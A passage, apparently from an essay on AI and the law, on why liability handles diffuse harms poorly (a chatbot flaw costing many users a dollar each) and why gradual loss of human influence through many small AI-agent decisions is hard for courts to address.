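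Liability works less well when the harm is spread across many people. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot costs 10 million users one dollar each on average, and a filter that would prevent it costs $2 million. The developer should install the filter, since it would prevent $10 million of harm. But no user will go to court over a dollar, so the developer may never have to justify leaving the filter out unless a regulator or a group of users challenges it. Hilbert mentions related difficulties, including harms that appear only after release and the problem of dividing blame among the many companies that build one system.

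Gradual loss of influence is even harder for the law to address. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that billions of AI agents could obey existing law while making small, rapid decisions that are each harmless but add up to serious damage. The ten hospitals could produce a similar result with tools. A court could find that each hospital had a reasonable basis for ending its independent assessments and hold none of them liable.
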